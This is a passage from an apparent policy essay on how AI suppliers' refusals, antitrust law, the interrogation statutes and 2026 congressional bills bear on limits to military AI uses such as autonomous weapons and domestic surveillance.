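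Companies also differ in how likely they are to refuse. If four would certainly refuse and one would certainly accept, the average probability of refusing is still 0.8, but the government always finds a supplier. The outcome depends on the least reluctant company whose model is good enough. The Pentagon likewise needed only one willing profession when it moved from psychiatrists to psychologists.

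### What competitors may agree on

If separate refusals fail because one company accepts, the obvious remedy is for the companies to refuse together. They already agree on some limits, at least in public. When OpenAI announced its agreement, it listed three limits: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It said that several other leading laboratories generally shared these limits.

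OpenAI asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic, but OpenAI did not ask other companies to refuse anything. It also expected to join a working group that the department planned to convene with leading laboratories and cloud providers. Common terms would have stopped the companies from competing to offer the loosest limits. But they would also have let the department tell any company that wanted stricter limits, as Anthropic did, that its competitors had already accepted looser ones.

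A true joint refusal would be legally risky because Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Each company may set, publish and keep its own limits, even knowing that its competitors have similar ones. The legal risk arises when companies exchange promises, so that one refuses because another has promised to do the same.

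The closest precedent also involved a government customer. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers whom the city of Washington paid to defend poor people stopped taking new cases until it raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that this was an illegal boycott, even if higher fees would have meant better legal defence. AI companies could reply that they were giving up sales, not demanding more money. They could also cite a 1982 decision that protected Black residents of Mississippi who boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. But those residents were customers making a political demand, whereas AI companies sell competing products.

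The companies would probably argue that competition pushes each of them to accept unsafe uses, but that argument has a poor record. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar one from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would lead to dangerous structures. The Court has been slower to condemn other rules of professional associations. The medical rule against taking part in executions is also a joint refusal by people who compete for work. A court might likewise judge an AI industry body's published code case by case, but the body's members would be taking a legal risk.

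The companies' own customer could also bring an antitrust case over a joint refusal. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act, and the government can sue for three times its losses when it is the injured buyer. Companies may ask the department beforehand whether it would challenge a plan, but the department belongs to the same administration that wants the models.

Joint lobbying is much safer than joint refusal. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law generally does not apply to competitors who petition the government together. AI companies can therefore agree to ask Congress to ban a use, even if they can't safely agree to refuse it in the meantime.

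### What the interrogation statutes added

Congress has replaced professional restraint with law once before, on interrogation. The Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005 allowed only techniques listed in the Army's interrogation manual for anyone in the Defense Department's custody. It also banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in US custody anywhere, and defined such treatment by the Constitution's existing protections.

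Unlike the professional codes, these rules applied to interrogators as well as advisers, whether or not they belonged to an association or held a licence. The Pentagon could replace a psychiatrist with a psychologist, but neither could make a technique lawful in military custody if it was not listed in the Army's manual. The Army rewrote the manual in 2006 and explicitly prohibited waterboarding, hooding and the use of dogs.

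But the manual's limits did not cover the CIA, and the broader ban again depended on interpretation. In July 2007 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the CIA could lawfully use six techniques, including prolonged sleep deprivation and slapping. Congress voted in 2008 to apply the manual to the CIA, but President Bush vetoed the bill. In January 2009 President Obama imposed the same limit by executive order, which a successor could have revoked with another order.

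Congress closed that gap in November 2015, in the defence authorisation act for 2016. The new section applied the manual to every US agency holding someone in an armed conflict, with an exception for federal law enforcement. It also required the government to give the Red Cross prompt access to detainees. When Trump took office in 2017, he said he thought torture worked, but bringing it back would have required Congress to change the statute. His defence secretary, James Mattis, also opposed torture, so the statute may not be the only reason it did not return.

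The statute still relies on a manual that the executive branch writes. Congress limited the executive's discretion by requiring regular reviews to ensure that the techniques involve no force or threat of force, and by making the department publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect. But an appendix to the manual allows interrogators to isolate some detainees and limit them to four hours' sleep in every 24. Enforcement is also mostly up to the executive. Under the 2005 act, an interrogator can cite good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice as a defence.

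### Directive 3000.09 and the proposals in Congress

The rules on autonomous weapons are roughly where the CIA's interrogation rules were in 2009. Directive 3000.09, first published in 2012, is still only a policy that the department can rewrite. It does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to review most new ones before development and again before use, unless the department waives the reviews for urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI notes that last year's defence authorisation act has a provision on these waivers, so Congress has begun to watch how the department uses them.

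The directive also barely covers AI that recommends a target to a person, which is closer to what Claude did in Maven. House members want to require guidelines for AI that helps with planning, target development or the choice of weapon, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, but the department would still write those guidelines.

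The Senate's draft would go further. Its section 1647 would put a review much like the directive's into statute. The draft would also ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, from applying lethal force without appropriate human judgement, and from monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026)). Senator Elissa Slotkin had proposed three similar bans (Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026)). Her bill would have let the secretary waive the weapons ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system made no more errors than a trained person. Just Security notes that in early tests Maven correctly identified 60 per cent of tanks and human analysts 84 per cent, so a weapon with Maven's record would have failed her condition. The committee dropped the waiver.

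| Proposal (2026) | What it would do | Last reported step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Ban AI nuclear launch, domestic mass surveillance and, with a waiver, lethal autonomous weapons without human judgement | Introduced; the Senate draft has similar bans |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed) | Require review and testing of autonomous weapons and military AI | Introduced in June; basis of section 1647 |
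| HALO Act (Schiff) | Make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements | Introduced |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Require audits of high-consequence AI and ban its use in nuclear targeting | Introduced in June |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs) | Require human oversight of lethal force and a non-AI check on AI-generated targets | Referred to a House committee in July |
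| House defence authorisation bill | Order the department to update Directive 3000.09 and set up AI incident reporting | Passed by the House in July |
| Senate defence authorisation bill | Put the review into statute and ban three uses | Approved by committee in June |

The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared it with a Senate text that only the committee had approved. The two chambers must agree on one version, which usually passes in December or January. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

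Some legislation has fairly good prospects. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican majority included section 1647, which largely follows a bill by two Democrats, in the committee's base text. But the text would also make it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and its surveillance protections are less specific than those in rival bills.

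Some of the wording would leave the department a lot of discretion. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". An engineer could therefore avoid the supervision requirement by designing a weapon for which supervision was not appropriate. The under secretary for research and engineering, or someone else the secretary chose, would be responsible for the review. Emil Michael, who wrote the memo calling Anthropic a risk, holds that office. The section probably covers software that only recommends targets, because it regulates AI capabilities as well as weapons. But it exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a department lawyer might use this to argue that such software needs no review.

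No bill fully defines how much human judgement is enough, according to Just Security. US and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in Iran over 40 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. A law that requires a person to approve each strike would change little if that person had only seconds to check it.

Even so, a new statutory ban would bind the department whichever supplier it used, which no supplier's policy could do. The ban would narrow every "any lawful use" contract at once, including xAI's and Google's. It would also strengthen OpenAI's clause on weapons, which applies only where law or policy requires human control.

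The bills would do much less for a supplier that refuses. Just Security sorts their safeguards into five groups: human control, training, testing, monitoring and prohibited uses. None of these protects a company from retaliation. If the Senate draft became law, a company could still be excluded for refusing a use that remained legal.

### Whether to leave the limits to law alone

In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) argues that a cabinet secretary and a chief executive should not settle the limits of military AI by private bargaining. A contractual limit lasts only as long as the supplier can resist pressure, he writes, but limits "grounded in law" can become stable expectations. Elected representatives would debate them in public, and no company would lose business by keeping them. One could go further and say that suppliers should have no limits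 of their own, since any such limit lets a private company forbid what Congress has chosen to permit.

Castro does not go that far. He thinks a company may decline to sell for uses it considers unsafe, and he mentions robot makers that jointly pledged not to weaponise general-purpose robots. He also compares built-in safeguards to the layered controls used in other high-risk industries. He seems right to allow refusal, because Congress has often made no decision about a particular use. When no legislator has considered a use, its legality is weak evidence that the public wants it.

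Law is also slow. The CIA began using its harsh techniques in 2002, and Congress took until 2015 to bind every agency to the Army's manual. Pete Hegseth's 30-day target for putting new models into use leaves legislators far less time. AI can also make an existing practice, such as buying location data, much more intrusive without any change in the law. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand tries to anticipate this in her bill, which defines a category of AI products that includes any dossier, watchlist, score or profile organised around an identifiable person, wherever the data came from (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

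Governments could set limits themselves by writing them into their procurement requirements. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, recommends this in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). A ministry would reject any system that could not meet the laws of war and give extra credit for features such as traceability. If several large buyers adopted the same requirements, suppliers would have a reason to build every product to meet them. She regards this as an interim measure that cannot replace binding rules. The approach also depends on buyers wanting the limits, and in 2026 the Department of War was using its purchasing power to remove them.

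A supplier's refusal can also help bring about a law. In June, less than four months after Anthropic refused, the Senate committee approved bans on much the same uses as the company's two limits. Other events, including the war with Iran, also put military AI on the agenda, and the committee might have acted anyway. But the dispute publicized a gap in the law that the department and its suppliers could otherwise have filled in private contracts.
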